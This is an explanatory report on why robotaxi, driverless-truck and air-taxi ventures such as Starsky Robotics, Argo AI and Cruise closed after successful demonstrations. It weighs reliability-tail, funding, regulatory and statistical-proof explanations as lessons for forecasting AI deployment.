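# Why self-driving and air-taxi ventures closed after successful demonstrations, and what that means for forecasting AI deployment

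## What the ventures demonstrated and how they ended

A self-driving car uses sensors and software in place of a human driver, and a robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers. An air taxi is a small aircraft, usually electric, that would carry one or a few passengers over short distances, in some designs without a pilot. Since the mid-2010s, carmakers, technology companies and venture capitalists have put billions of dollars into such vehicles. A number of ventures demonstrated working vehicles, but several of them then stopped. The driverless-truck company Starsky Robotics closed in 2020, and Uber gave up its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the same year. The air-taxi developer Kitty Hawk and the self-driving company Argo AI closed in 2022. In 2024, General Motors (GM) stopped funding the robotaxis of its subsidiary Cruise.

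Other companies carried on, chiefly Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet and sells rides in driverless cars. So the closures do not show that the task was impossible. They do raise the question of what a vehicle needs, beyond a successful demonstration, to come into regular use. The same question applies to forecasts of how other artificial intelligence (AI) systems will spread.

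### One drive through San Francisco

Press coverage uses words like "driverless" and "robotaxi" loosely, but one example can show the differences between a demonstration, a test and a deployment. Suppose a passenger rides a Cruise car across San Francisco in September 2023. The trip is a demonstration if Cruise's engineers picked the route and the hour, and ran it once or a few times to show that the car could do it. It is a test with a safety driver if a Cruise employee sits behind the wheel ready to step in. It is driverless operation if the car drives on public roads with no human in the vehicle able to take control. Deployment means regular use by paying customers, with none of the developer's staff on hand to take over. Broad deployment, which Cruise never came close to, means use across most of the places where people do the task. For taxi rides, that is nearly every city in the world.

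Engineers also sort these systems by level, usually on the scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, a standards body for the car and aerospace industries. The levels run from 0, no automation, to 5, and differ in how the system and a human split the work. At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and deals with whatever the system misses. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within set conditions, but a person has to take over when it sends an alert. A Level 4 system also drives within set conditions, but it doesn't need a person to take over. If a sensor breaks or the car reaches the edge of the area it can handle, it brings itself to a safe stop, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on the hazard lights, so the passenger crossing San Francisco could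 be asleep. A Level 5 system can do all of this without being limited to set conditions.

Carmakers use the label Level 2+ for systems that do more than ordinary Level 2 but still only assist a driver who must stay attentive. SAE International rejects fractional or qualified levels on the ground that they blur the division of tasks between driver and system. Ford turned to Level 2+, among other things, when it gave up on Argo.

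A Level 4 system has an operational design domain: the places, speeds, hours and weather in which its makers intend it to work. Cruise's domain grew during 2023. Its earlier permit let it charge for rides only between 10pm and 6am, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023). On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services in the state, removed that limit. The CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* allowed Cruise to carry fare-paying passengers throughout San Francisco, at any hour, with no safety driver. The car did not need to change for Cruise to start selling daytime rides. Domain limits generally follow the limits of the technology, but companies also set them for business reasons, and in this case a regulator influenced them.

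An automation level means little without the driving conditions it applies to. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, as SAE International points out, because an enclosed track is an easy place to drive. A level also doesn't measure how well a system works. According to SAE International, no set of tests can establish a level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it intends the system to do, so a prototype meant for Level 4 counts as Level 4 even with a test driver in it. A company can therefore truthfully announce a Level 4 car years before it is willing to run one without a test driver. Specialists sometimes confuse the levels too. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, a long review of the field by Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, at one point describes Level 4 as driving unsupervised in all conditions, which is closer to Level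 5.

Robotaxi companies that remove the driver from the car still employ remote assistants, who advise or direct a vehicle from a distance when it cannot determine how to proceed. If the car in San Francisco stops for an object in its lane, an assistant can look through the cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car to go on. The car still does the driving in this case, whereas someone who steers or brakes from a distance is a remote driver. SAE International does not count remote driving as automation.

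### What each venture had shown

In Starsky's best-known demonstration, on 16 June 2019, a Volvo truck with nobody in the cab drove 9.4 miles along the Florida Turnpike among ordinary traffic. The trucking magazine CCJ described the conditions in *Starsky makes truck history with record unmanned run* (2019). Starsky's team had driven the route heavily for two months with a safety driver aboard. The run took place early in the morning, in light traffic and near-perfect weather, with an unloaded trailer and escort vehicles ahead and behind. A remote driver 200 miles away steered the truck out of a rest area, ordered a lane change, and took it off the highway at the end. He drove about 0.2 miles of the route, according to the company's founder, quoted in FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics tests first unmanned autonomous truck on public highway in Florida*. For the rest, the truck relied on lane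 keeping and adaptive cruise control while he watched.

That was driverless operation, since no human was in the vehicle. But the system did lane keeping and cruise control while a person watched from an office, which looks more like Level 2 than Level 4. Starsky had three such trucks at the time, alongside 36 ordinary ones with drivers.

Argo got further, and announced on 17 May that its cars were operating in Miami and Austin without a driver during daytime business hours (Argo AI, 2022). The passengers were Argo employees who booked through an internal test app, a spokeswoman told Claims Journal (2022). Argo's technology was also serving customers of the ride-hailing company Lyft and the retailer Walmart in pilot programmes, but by its own account Argo had not yet brought driverless cars into that commercial work. Smart Cities Dive (2022) later wrote that Argo had begun a driverless robotaxi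 service that May, but such a service would have been closer to deployment than the employee rides Argo was running.

Of the five, only Cruise reached deployment. *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) lists services in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix, and gives a co-founder's figure of up to 10,000 rides a week. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another driver had hit. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise paused its operations nationwide. It resumed driving in 2024 with humans aboard, but none of the earlier services was running when GM ended its funding that December (GM, 2024).

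ATG had shown the least on the road, having only tested its cars on public streets with a safety driver. Aurora (2020), the start-up that bought the unit, credited it with "tremendous headway on many fronts". But according to the German broadcaster DW's *Autonomous cars sector struggles to stay on course* (2020), the cars underperformed once ATG resumed road tests after a fatal collision.

Kitty Hawk falls outside the SAE scale, which covers only road vehicles. Its most advanced aircraft, the electric Heaviside, could fly itself for up to about 100 miles and won airworthiness approval from the US Air Force in 2021, according to the aviation news service AIN (2022). Vertiflite's *Kittyhawk Winding Down* (2022) notes that it had one seat. Before it can fly paying passengers, a company needs type certification, which is the civil regulator's approval of an aircraft design and is separate from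 military approval.

The ventures had very different amounts of money behind them. Starsky raised about $21 million in total, according to *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020), while GM put more than $10 billion into Cruise. Ford and Volkswagen had given Argo nearly $4 billion in cash and intellectual property by mid-2021, according to *Could the ‘Pittsburgh left’ help Argo AI win the self-driving car race?* (Los Angeles Times, 2021). ATG had Uber's backing and also raised $1 billion from outside investors, as itemised in *Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group* (Debevoise & Plimpton, 2020). Kitty Hawk depended on one wealthy backer, Google co-founder Larry Page, according to *Flying-car company backed by Google co-founder Larry Page will shut down* (Bergen and Johnsson, 2022). The date and reasons for Argo's closure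 come from Ford's *F Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022).

| Venture | Backers | Most advanced thing shown | Date and form of the ending | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starsky Robotics | Shasta Ventures, Trucks VC and others, about $21 million | One 9.4-mile highway run with an empty cab and a remote driver | March 2020, wound down | CCJ, Crowe, FreightWaves |
| Uber ATG | Uber; Toyota and Denso ($667 million); SoftBank Vision Fund ($333 million) | Road tests with a safety driver | 7 December 2020, sold to Aurora with its staff | Debevoise & Plimpton, Aurora, DW |
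| Kitty Hawk | Larry Page | Single-seat autonomous electric aircraft with US Air Force airworthiness approval | 21 September 2022, wound down | AIN, Bergen and Johnsson, Vertiflite |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen, nearly $4 billion | Driverless rides for employees in two cities, in business hours | 26 October 2022, wound down | Claims Journal, Los Angeles Times, Ford, Argo AI |
| Cruise | GM, more than $10 billion | Driverless rides for paying passengers, up to 10,000 a week | 10 December 2024, absorbed by GM | GM, Wessling |

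### How they ended

Starsky, Kitty Hawk and Argo wound down, meaning they stopped work and let their staff go. Part of a company usually survives a wind-down. Starsky's founder was still trying to sell its patents when he announced the closure. Wisk Aero, Kitty Hawk's joint venture with Boeing, continued without it. Several hundred of Argo's engineers went to Ford to improve its driver-assistance system, BlueCruise.

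ATG's sale was different because its team continued the work under another owner. Its 1,200 employees joined a company of 600, according to Crowe (2020), in *Uber sells self-driving unit to Aurora, ending a tumultuous era*. Although Uber was the seller, it invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake, or 40% counting the stakes of ATG's staff and investors, as Chapman and Hull (2020) reported in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*. The deal valued Aurora at $10 billion. DW gives the price of ATG as $4 billion, which is 40% of that valuation, so Uber and its partners seem to have received shares and little or no cash. Investors had valued ATG at $7.25 billion the year before.

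GM, which already owned about 90% of Cruise, absorbed the company. It planned to buy the rest and combine Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance for personally owned cars. GM's vehicles may still use some of Cruise's technology, but the robotaxi business closed, so for forecasting robotaxis, Cruise's ending is more like Argo's than ATG's.

A few related ventures fit the same pattern. In 2021, Lyft sold its self-driving unit, Level 5, to a Toyota subsidiary, and Cruise bought the start-up Voyage. Amazon bought the robotaxi developer Zoox in 2020 for about half its 2018 valuation and kept it running. Apple dropped its car project in 2024 without having shown the public a car.

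### The explanations, and the evidence for them

Commentators and the companies themselves have offered four main explanations for the closures. One is that the vehicles coped with ordinary conditions but failed too often in rare ones for anyone to remove the human supervisor at scale. Another is that the money ran out because backers wanted a return sooner than the engineers could produce one. A third is that permit and certification requirements kept working vehicles out of paid service or made the wait too expensive. The fourth is that crashes led to legal liability and a loss of public trust.

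These can all be partly true of the same company. Unreliable technology prolongs the work, which uses up money, and a crash can bring in the regulator. It is useful to identify the binding constraint, the obstacle whose removal would have let the venture continue when removing the others would not. This is hard, and not only for the ventures that closed. Dong and colleagues report that researchers have reached no consensus on which obstacles hold autonomous vehicles back or which to tackle first.

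A funder's press release is better evidence of what the funder did than of why. GM attributed its exit to the time and money that growth would need and to a crowded market. It did not mention the injured pedestrian or the suspended permits, which Wessling considers central to Cruise's troubles. Ford likewise called its decision on Argo strategic, while DBusiness' *Ford Posts Q3 Loss, Refocuses Capital Spending for Advanced Driving Systems* adds that Argo had first failed to attract new investors.

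Insiders know more about why a venture closed, but they have their own reasons to present the closure a certain way. Starsky's founder wrote that the approach was right and that timing was mostly to blame. Kitty Hawk gave no reason. The Washington Times (2022), citing Business Insider, quoted an unnamed employee as saying that the company "couldn't see a way forward". Sergio Cecutta, an outside consultant, told Aviation Week that he thought Heaviside had arrived before its market (*Kittyhawk To Shut Down; Wisk Aero To Continue*, 2022). Neither remark is enough to choose between the four explanations with much confidence.

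When Ford left Argo, Lienert and White (2022), in *Ford posts loss, takes sharp turn away from automated driving*, contrasted its retreat with GM's decision to increase its commitment to Cruise. Two years later GM had left as well, which makes Ford look less like an outlier. Waymo, however, showed that a company could put driverless cars into paid service and keep them there. It had Alphabet's money and a different system, though, so its success is only indirect evidence about what Argo or Cruise would have achieved with more time.

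## The case that the technology was not reliable enough

A demonstration consists mostly of ordinary driving, so it can succeed years before it is safe to remove the human supervisor. People who blame the technology think this is what happened to the closed ventures. In *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle*, Hawke, E and colleagues (2021), engineers at the British self-driving company Wayve, weighed four possible reasons why driverless cars had not spread: the effort of safety engineering, unit economics (what one vehicle earns against what it costs), regulation, and "technical scalability" (how quickly driving software can cope with new situations well enough for deployment). They put most of the blame on technical scalability. They argued that time and money would take care of the safety engineering, that regulators had shown they were willing, and that investors knew how to fund a product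 until scale made it cheap.

Argo closed the following year after failing to attract new investors, which undercut the part about investors. Wayve also had an interest in the conclusion, because it was developing the kind of machine-learned driver that the paper recommends. Stefan Seltz-Axmacher had made a similar case in 2020, when he was closing Starsky Robotics and had no product left to promote.

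### Starsky's attempt to remove the driver

Seltz-Axmacher started Starsky in 2015 with Kartik Tiwari. They planned to automate only the highway part of each trip and have remote drivers handle the roads at either end. In 2017 Seltz-Axmacher described one person in an office looking after 18 to 20 trucks at once, according to FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations*. Starsky needed the revenue from its ordinary trucks to pay for its planned growth.

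Starsky's early tests went well. It hauled its first automated load on the Florida Turnpike in February 2017. CCJ reported that one of its trucks carried hurricane relief 68 miles through Florida that September, and the person in the cab did not have to intervene. In March 2018 investors put in $16.5 million, most of what Starsky ever raised.

Seltz-Axmacher wrote that safety engineering was "more or less the only thing we did" from September 2017 until the unmanned run of June 2019. Posky (2020), in *Starsky Robotics Shuts Down, CEO Says Self-driving Industry Is Losing Steam*, quotes his description of the work, in which engineers document a system until they know the conditions under which it will fail and how bad each failure would be. They then measure how often those conditions arise to estimate how likely the product is to hurt someone. Starsky's team built a backup system, tested the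 truck until it failed, fixed the fault and began again. After the 9.4-mile run, the company planned to repeat the test on new hardware with paying freight, and to have 25 driverless trucks by 2020.

Starsky ran out of money before any of that happened. A $20 million funding round fell apart in November 2019, and the company furloughed most of its employees. An internal memo that December listed Embark, Cruise, Tesla, Nikola Motor and Amazon among the companies interested in buying Starsky, but none did. A former senior vice president told FreightWaves that the cash was gone by the end of January 2020. Seltz-Axmacher announced the closure on 19 March.

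He explained it in a post on Medium, writing that the industry's biggest problem was that "supervised machine learning doesn't live up to the hype". Supervised learning means training a program on examples labeled with the right answer, such as camera images in which people have marked the pedestrians. In the passage Crowe quotes, he said that progress had seemed likely to keep accelerating but had instead followed an S-curve, in which fast gains flatten out. He gave two reasons for the flattening. As a model improves, it becomes harder to find situations it has not mastered, and the data must be more accurate to improve it further.

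FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure* includes his estimate that getting from "sometimes working" to statistically reliable took 10 to 1,000 times more work. Rival companies had shown investors trucks that could sometimes decide to change lanes or drive on surface streets. His range is a practitioner's impression, and it is wide enough to fit very different timetables. He also thought the flattening explained why small teams could keep pace with large ones. Starsky had about 30 engineers and was, by his count, one of three companies to have tested on public roads with nobody aboard.

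### The reliability tail

Seltz-Axmacher's claim about rising costs follows from how rare some driving situations are. A test fleet that drives 10,000 miles a week and meets a temporary lane closure every 100 miles would give its engineers about 100 examples a week, and they would soon have the problem under control. The same fleet would meet a situation that comes up once in 10 million miles, such as a mattress sliding off a truck in fog, about once in 19 years.

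Engineers could ignore a single such situation, but if there are 1,000 different ones, each equally rare, the fleet will encounter one about once a week, and it will almost always be a new one. Fixing that week's problem removes only a thousandth of the remaining failures. Engineers call these many kinds of rare situation the long tail, or the reliability tail. Together they determine how often a system fails once it can handle the common cases.

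Waymo's researchers measured how rare difficult driving scenes are when they built *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset of such scenes. They ran an automated search over their driving logs and found that 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the data, met their criteria. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those results, leaving 0.03% of the original driving, or roughly one mile in 3,000. Many of these scenes were things like complicated intersections and close encounters with pedestrians, so the situations that cause deaths are presumably much rarer still.

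*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) shows that rarity also makes learning inefficient. At each step of training a neural network, the program calculates which parameter adjustment would improve the result for each example in a batch, then applies the average. If only a few examples in a million contain anything dangerous, nearly all of that average comes from uneventful driving, and the contribution from the dangerous examples is too small to distinguish from noise.

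Liu and Feng estimate how much noise uneventful examples add to training. They define the rarity r as −log10(p), where p is the fraction of examples that matter for safety, so one example in a million gives r = 6. They assume that uneventful examples contribute nothing on average, and that the contributions of dangerous and uneventful examples are typically the same size. The variance of the ordinary average is then at least 10^r times that of an average that keeps only the contributions of the dangerous examples, which is at least a million times when r = 6. They acknowledge that these assumptions hold only approximately, and best at the start of training. The direction of the result matters more than the exact factor, because a system that improves gets into fewer dangerous situations, which lowers p and makes the next improvement harder to learn. They also report that the imbalance between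 common and rare objects in perception often exceeds a million to one, while the standard methods for correcting it usually handle less than a thousand to one.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, describes the same difficulty as a "march of nines". Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as going from 90% success to 99%. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him why self-driving had taken so long. Karpathy recalled a ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, which he got through a friend who worked on what is now Waymo. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. More than a decade later, he considered the job unfinished. He said a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine, and each further nine takes the same amount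 of work again. His team at Tesla achieved two or three nines in about five years.

One perfect ride is weak evidence of reliability because even a poor system will often produce one. A car that fails on average once every 100 miles will complete about nine in ten 10-mile trips without failing. To match American drivers, a car would have to average only about one fatal crash every 100 million miles.

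Karpathy did not say whether his nines refer to miles, trips or something else, and the number of nines depends on the unit. A car that succeeds on 99.9% of miles succeeds on about 99% of 10-mile trips, so it has three nines measured by miles and two measured by trips. His account also implies less work than Seltz-Axmacher's. If every nine takes the same amount of work, going from one nine to eight takes seven times as much as the first nine did, which is below the bottom of Seltz-Axmacher's range.

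*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo paper, reports measurements that bear on this difference. Waymo trained a family of models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers to predict how a car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds. The models' prediction error fell as a power law of the computing used in training, so each tenfold cut in error takes the same multiple of computing. If, hypothetically, error fell with the square root of computing, that multiple would be 100. The cost of each further nine would then multiply, as Seltz-Axmacher thought, but more computing would keep reducing error, whereas progress on an S-curve levels off.

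The measured error is an average over all kinds of driving, most of it routine, so it may fall without much change in rare situations. A finding by Baniodeh and colleagues suggests that these situations matter. For the same amount of training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which left more of the compute for training on additional data. They suspect this is partly because driving models need more examples to learn the less common kinds of driving.

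### How many miles would show that a car is safe

Even a company whose cars handled rare situations safely would have had trouble proving it by test driving. Suppose a car has a probability F of being involved in a death in any given mile, and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − F, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n.

Now suppose a fleet has driven n miles with no deaths, and its developer wants to claim that the true rate is below F. If the true rate were F or higher, a record this clean would occur with a probability of at most (1 − F)^n. The developer can make the claim at confidence level C once that probability is down to 1 − C:

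(1 − F)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). When F is very small, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

A self-driving fleet has to drive without a death for about three times the average distance between deaths at the benchmark rate to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is lower, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), uses the American rate for 2013 as its benchmark, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. The fleet would therefore need to drive about 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years if they drove day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

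That minimum assumes that nobody dies during the test. By the same reasoning, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion, for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller safety advantage would take even more miles to detect.

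The formula also gives the highest death rate that is still plausible after a given number of miles without a death. The table shows this rate for several distances, and its last column gives the chance that a car ten times as deadly as the average human driver would cover the distance without killing anyone.

| Miles driven without a death | Highest death rate not ruled out at 95% confidence, per 100 million miles | Multiple of the human rate | Chance that a car ten times as deadly would have the same clean record |
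|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (Google's test fleet, 2009 to 2015) | 230 | 211 | 87% |
| 3 million | 100 | 92 | 72% |
| 10 million | 30 | 27 | 34% |
| 100 million | 3 | 2.7 | under 0.01% |
| 275 million | 1.09 | 1 | under 0.01% |

So a company with 3 million clean test miles could rule out that its car was 100 times as deadly as a human driver, but it would have little evidence about whether the car was ten times as deadly. Less serious events are more frequent, so testing for them takes less driving. With no failures, 3.9 million miles would be enough to show that a car matched the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million would be enough for reported crashes.

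Test cars did crash, however, and a few million miles can be enough to reveal a poor record. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers reports that five manufacturers filed between September 2014 and March 2017, found one crash for every 42,017 miles of autonomous driving, against one for about every 500,000 miles in conventional cars. This comparison is too harsh on the test cars, because drivers of ordinary cars often don't report minor bumps. The most common collision was another car running into the back of the test car, and in 60% of cases the impact was slight. Kalra and Paddock estimate that conventional cars have 382 crashes per 100 million miles once unreported ones are included, or one every 262,000 miles. By that estimate the test cars still crashed about six times as often, though often because another car hit them.

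In December 2025 a contributor to the System Safety mailing list's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* discussion objected that the calculation treats a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. He argued that nobody would put a vehicle on the road without extensive precautions, and that these justify some confidence before the first test mile. He and his colleagues prefer to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

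A small example suggests that test miles often add little evidence of safety. Suppose engineers, after their analysis, are 90% sure their car is as safe as a human driver and think there is a 10% chance that it is ten times as deadly. Three million miles without a death would lower that 10% to about 7.6%. The critic is right that road miles are not the only evidence, but most of the proof then has to come from analysis, simulation and test tracks. Kalra and Paddock similarly recommend developing such methods, and add that some uncertainty would remain.

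Starsky had to rely on analysis to estimate the risk of its run. Seltz-Axmacher wrote that the truck had a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, which FreightWaves takes to mean a fatal one. The average American death rate over 9.4 miles is about one in ten million, so if FreightWaves has read him correctly, Starsky's own estimate made the run about ten times as risky as an average human-driven trip of that length. If he meant an accident of any kind, the estimate made the truck far safer than a human driver, whose chance of a reported crash over that distance is about one in 56,000. Under either reading, Starsky could not have got its figure by driving the route, since confirming odds of one in a million would take about 3 million runs without an accident. The estimate depended on Starsky having found all the important ways the truck could fail, so it would have missed the unforeseen failures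 that make up the tail.

### Whether reliability closed Starsky

Starsky does not fit the technological explanation well, because Seltz-Axmacher did not think his system was the problem. He blamed timing, including a freight recession that had lasted about 18 months and technology companies' disappointing share offerings in 2019, which had made investors cautious. Other evidence supports him. Investment in transport start-ups of all kinds fell by $25.2 billion in 2019, to $33.5 billion, according to figures from the research company PitchBook that Posky cites. In December 2019, Starsky told its drivers that its trucking business was losing money because of falling freight rates.

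Investors also disliked the business plan. Seltz-Axmacher wrote that they preferred a smaller company with a 90% profit margin to a larger one with a 50% margin, and a company that operates its own trucks has low margins. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Starsky Robotics Takes its Final Bow* (2020) quotes him as saying that even if Starsky had perfected general autonomy and fully proved its safety, it would still have needed years to put enough trucks on the road to make a profit. In *Starsky Robotics is very open about why their robotruck company died* (2020), Brad Templeton, an early adviser to Starsky, lists the shortcomings of deep learning as only one of several reasons the company closed, alongside what venture capitalists want, the oddities of trucking and a general lack of interest in safety.

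One way reliability still mattered was through its effect on investors. In an interview reported by Gizmodo Australia, Seltz-Axmacher said that venture capitalists had realised in early 2019 that they were putting a lot of money into self-driving and "not getting anything out". On this account, Starsky lost funding because other companies had failed to make their software dependable, even though Starsky had avoided relying on such software. Its bad timing was then partly a result of the reliability problem. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the rival truck developers TuSimple and Plus.ai had raised about $298 million and $200 million.

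Starsky's business plan required each remote driver to look after up to 20 trucks, which is possible only if the trucks seldom need help and can stop safely when they do. Starsky had not shown that its trucks could do this. On its Florida run, one remote driver watched one truck the whole way, which saves no labour. Starsky spent most of its $16.5 million from March 2018 in under two years, so another $20 million would probably have lasted about two more. That might have been long enough to run more unmanned trips, but it is a short time to get from three trucks under constant watch to a fleet that seldom needs help. Starsky stopped in November 2019 for lack of money, but if it had continued, poor reliability seems the most likely thing to have stopped it later.

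Seltz-Axmacher has since moved closer to the technological explanation. On the podcast Ride AI, he blamed the industry's overconfidence in machine learning and its belief in a single solution for every kind of autonomy. His new company, Polymath Robotics, makes navigation software for off-road vehicles.

Unreliable technology is a plausible explanation for the closure of Uber's ATG, whose cars underperformed when they went back to road tests. It fits less well with Cruise, which sold driverless rides in several cities, and with Waymo, which still does. Karpathy argues that Waymo's deployment remains small and that the company has moved its human supervisors to remote centres instead of removing them, but he also told Patel that he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system and was partly guessing. Waymo's service is good evidence that engineers can make cars handle rare situations well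 enough to run without a driver in chosen cities, so the technological explanation has to be about how long that takes and how much it costs.

### Learned driving since 2020

The methods that disappointed Seltz-Axmacher have changed a great deal. Most self-driving systems of his time were chains of separate modules that detected objects, predicted their movements and planned the car's path. The planning module often used hand-written rules, which Hawke and colleagues thought were the weak point because nobody can write a rule for every situation. An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with one neural network that turns camera images and other sensor data into steering and speed commands. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), such networks, when trained on millions of hours of driving, respond suitably to construction zones, emergency vehicles and odd behaviour by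 pedestrians without being programmed to.

Some developers go further and build on foundation models, large networks already trained on huge amounts of text and images. Waymo's research system EMMA, for example, uses Google's Gemini. They hope general knowledge can fill the gaps in driving data, much as it helps a person learn to drive in under 100 hours. Liu and Feng list better generalisation among the possible ways around the curse of rarity.

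Tests on rare scenes show uneven progress. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compared three models that reason in words before they act with three that do not, measuring how far each planned path strayed from a reference path. Alpamayo 1.5, a reasoning model, had an average error of 3.3, while each conventional system had an error of 10 or more. The paper concludes that reasoning models generalise better, but this holds for only two of the three. The third, AutoVLA, had the largest average error of all six, at 22.1. Even the best models' manoeuvres mostly received quality scores in a band that corresponds to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. *CLAP* (2026), which surveys EMMA, Alpamayo and similar systems, concludes that they all get substantially worse on rare scenarios because their training data contains so few.

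Other researchers have tried to reduce the cost of rare data, which was the core of Seltz-Axmacher's argument. According to a summary of earlier experiments in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), adding rare scenes to the training data improves a model more than adding the same amount of randomly chosen driving. A developer can therefore focus on the rare scenes, provided it can find them. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes a model that takes video from a single forward-facing camera and generates matching side and rear views, so footage of an unusual event from almost any car can become training data. In 53 simulated rare events, driving models trained on this generated video did better than models without that training, which struggled.

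These results weaken the claim that each improvement must cost more than the last. Generated data and general knowledge both substitute for miles on the road, and Starsky had neither in usable form. But all of the tests used recorded or simulated scenes, and 53 events are a tiny sample of rare events, which may number in the thousands. A simulator can also reproduce only the dangers that its makers thought of or found in their logs.

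Learned driving does not reduce the 275 million miles. It may make the problem harder, since retraining one large network can change how it behaves everywhere, including in situations it used to handle well. Miles that an earlier version drove are then weaker evidence about the current one. *AutoAgent0* (2026) avoids retraining by freezing the driving network and adding a second system that monitors for trouble while the car is moving and proposes a way out. A rule-based check must approve each proposal before it reaches the controls. Earlier test results for the frozen network remain useful, but the developer must also show that the second system intervenes when it should and only then.

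## The case that the money ran out first

Handling rare situations takes years of work that someone has to fund. Starsky relied on venture capitalists and stopped when a $20 million round fell apart. Argo can't have run out of money in the same sense, because it belonged mostly to Ford and Volkswagen, and Ford had $32 billion in cash at the end of the quarter in which it gave Argo up. The financial explanation works better if it is about the funding horizon, meaning how long backers will pay before they expect a return. On this view, Argo closed because the work would take longer than its backers were willing to fund, and a more patient owner would have kept it going.

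### Argo and its backers

Brian Salesky and Peter Rander founded Argo in late 2016. Salesky had helped start the Google project that became Waymo, and Rander had worked on self-driving at Uber. Ford committed $1 billion the following year. According to WardsAuto, Ford said at the time that it would need to see Level 4 vehicles on the road by 2021, about four years later.

Volkswagen joined Ford in backing Argo AI in 2020, contributing $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, worth $1.6 billion, as part of a wider alliance with Ford on electric and commercial vehicles (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*). The two carmakers then held equal stakes and together owned a majority. PitchBook valued Argo at $7.25 billion that year.

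Argo still had not taken the driver out of a car when the 2021 date passed, and when it began driverless rides for employees in May 2022, it needed new money. It had considered a stock market listing in the spring of 2021, but the market for such companies had since collapsed. Aurora's shares lost about 80% of their value in 2022, and Intel listed its Mobileye unit, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, at less than half the $50 billion it had reportedly wanted. *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown* (Wessling, 2022) reports that in July 2022 Argo closed its Washington, DC operation, where it had tested grocery deliveries for Walmart, and cut 150 jobs. *Ford reports mixed results, shuts down Argo* (Karaahmetovic, 2022) quotes Ford's statement that Argo had "been unable to attract new investors".

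On 26 October Ford announced that it would wind Argo down and write off $2.7 billion, which left Ford with a net loss of $827 million for the quarter. Ford had invested only about $500 million in cash, according to AP's *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss* (2022). Much of the rest of the write-off was a paper gain from 2020, when Volkswagen's investment raised the value of Ford's stake.

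Accounts also differ on why Volkswagen left. People familiar with the matter told Naughton and Raymunt that Ford's decision led Volkswagen to walk away, while All About Industries' *Moia seeks investors for autonomous shuttles* gives slow progress as the reason. Oliver Blume, Volkswagen's chief executive, said that "focus and speed count" when developing new technology. Volkswagen was not short of money either, since it had announced a €2.4 billion deal with the Chinese company Horizon Robotics earlier that month. Naughton and Raymunt also point out that the chief executives who had agreed the alliance, Jim Hackett at Ford and Herbert Diess at Volkswagen, had both been replaced by the time the project closed.

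### Ford's reasons

Jim Farley, who had succeeded Hackett, told analysts on Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022) that the industry had invested an estimated $100 billion or more in Level 4, but "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". John Lawler, the chief financial officer, said that it would take "five years plus" to generate a meaningful business. Ford moved its capital spending to Level 2+ and Level 3 systems because they would reach more customers sooner and bring in recurring revenue.

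Farley also gave a technical reason. He called broad deployment of Level 4 perhaps the toughest technical problem of our time and said it would need "significant breakthroughs" in several areas. Sensors had to become cheap and reliable. The driving software had to use little enough computing power that it would not limit the hours and conditions in which an electric car could operate. Neural networks had to learn to drive more safely than a person, even in complicated cities. Lawler, Ford's finance chief, linked this to the financial reason when he said the technology needed for profitable Level 4 service would take much longer than Ford had expected.

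Ford's executives also named costs that better software would not remove. A robotaxi business needs depots, a large fleet, and detailed maps of every area it serves. Farley thought it would need human drivers too, because the cars could not yet work in all weather. These costs lengthened the wait for a return. But Doug Field, who ran advanced product development, thought Ford was limited more by talent than by capital. Engineers like Argo's were scarce, and Ford wanted them working on Level 3.

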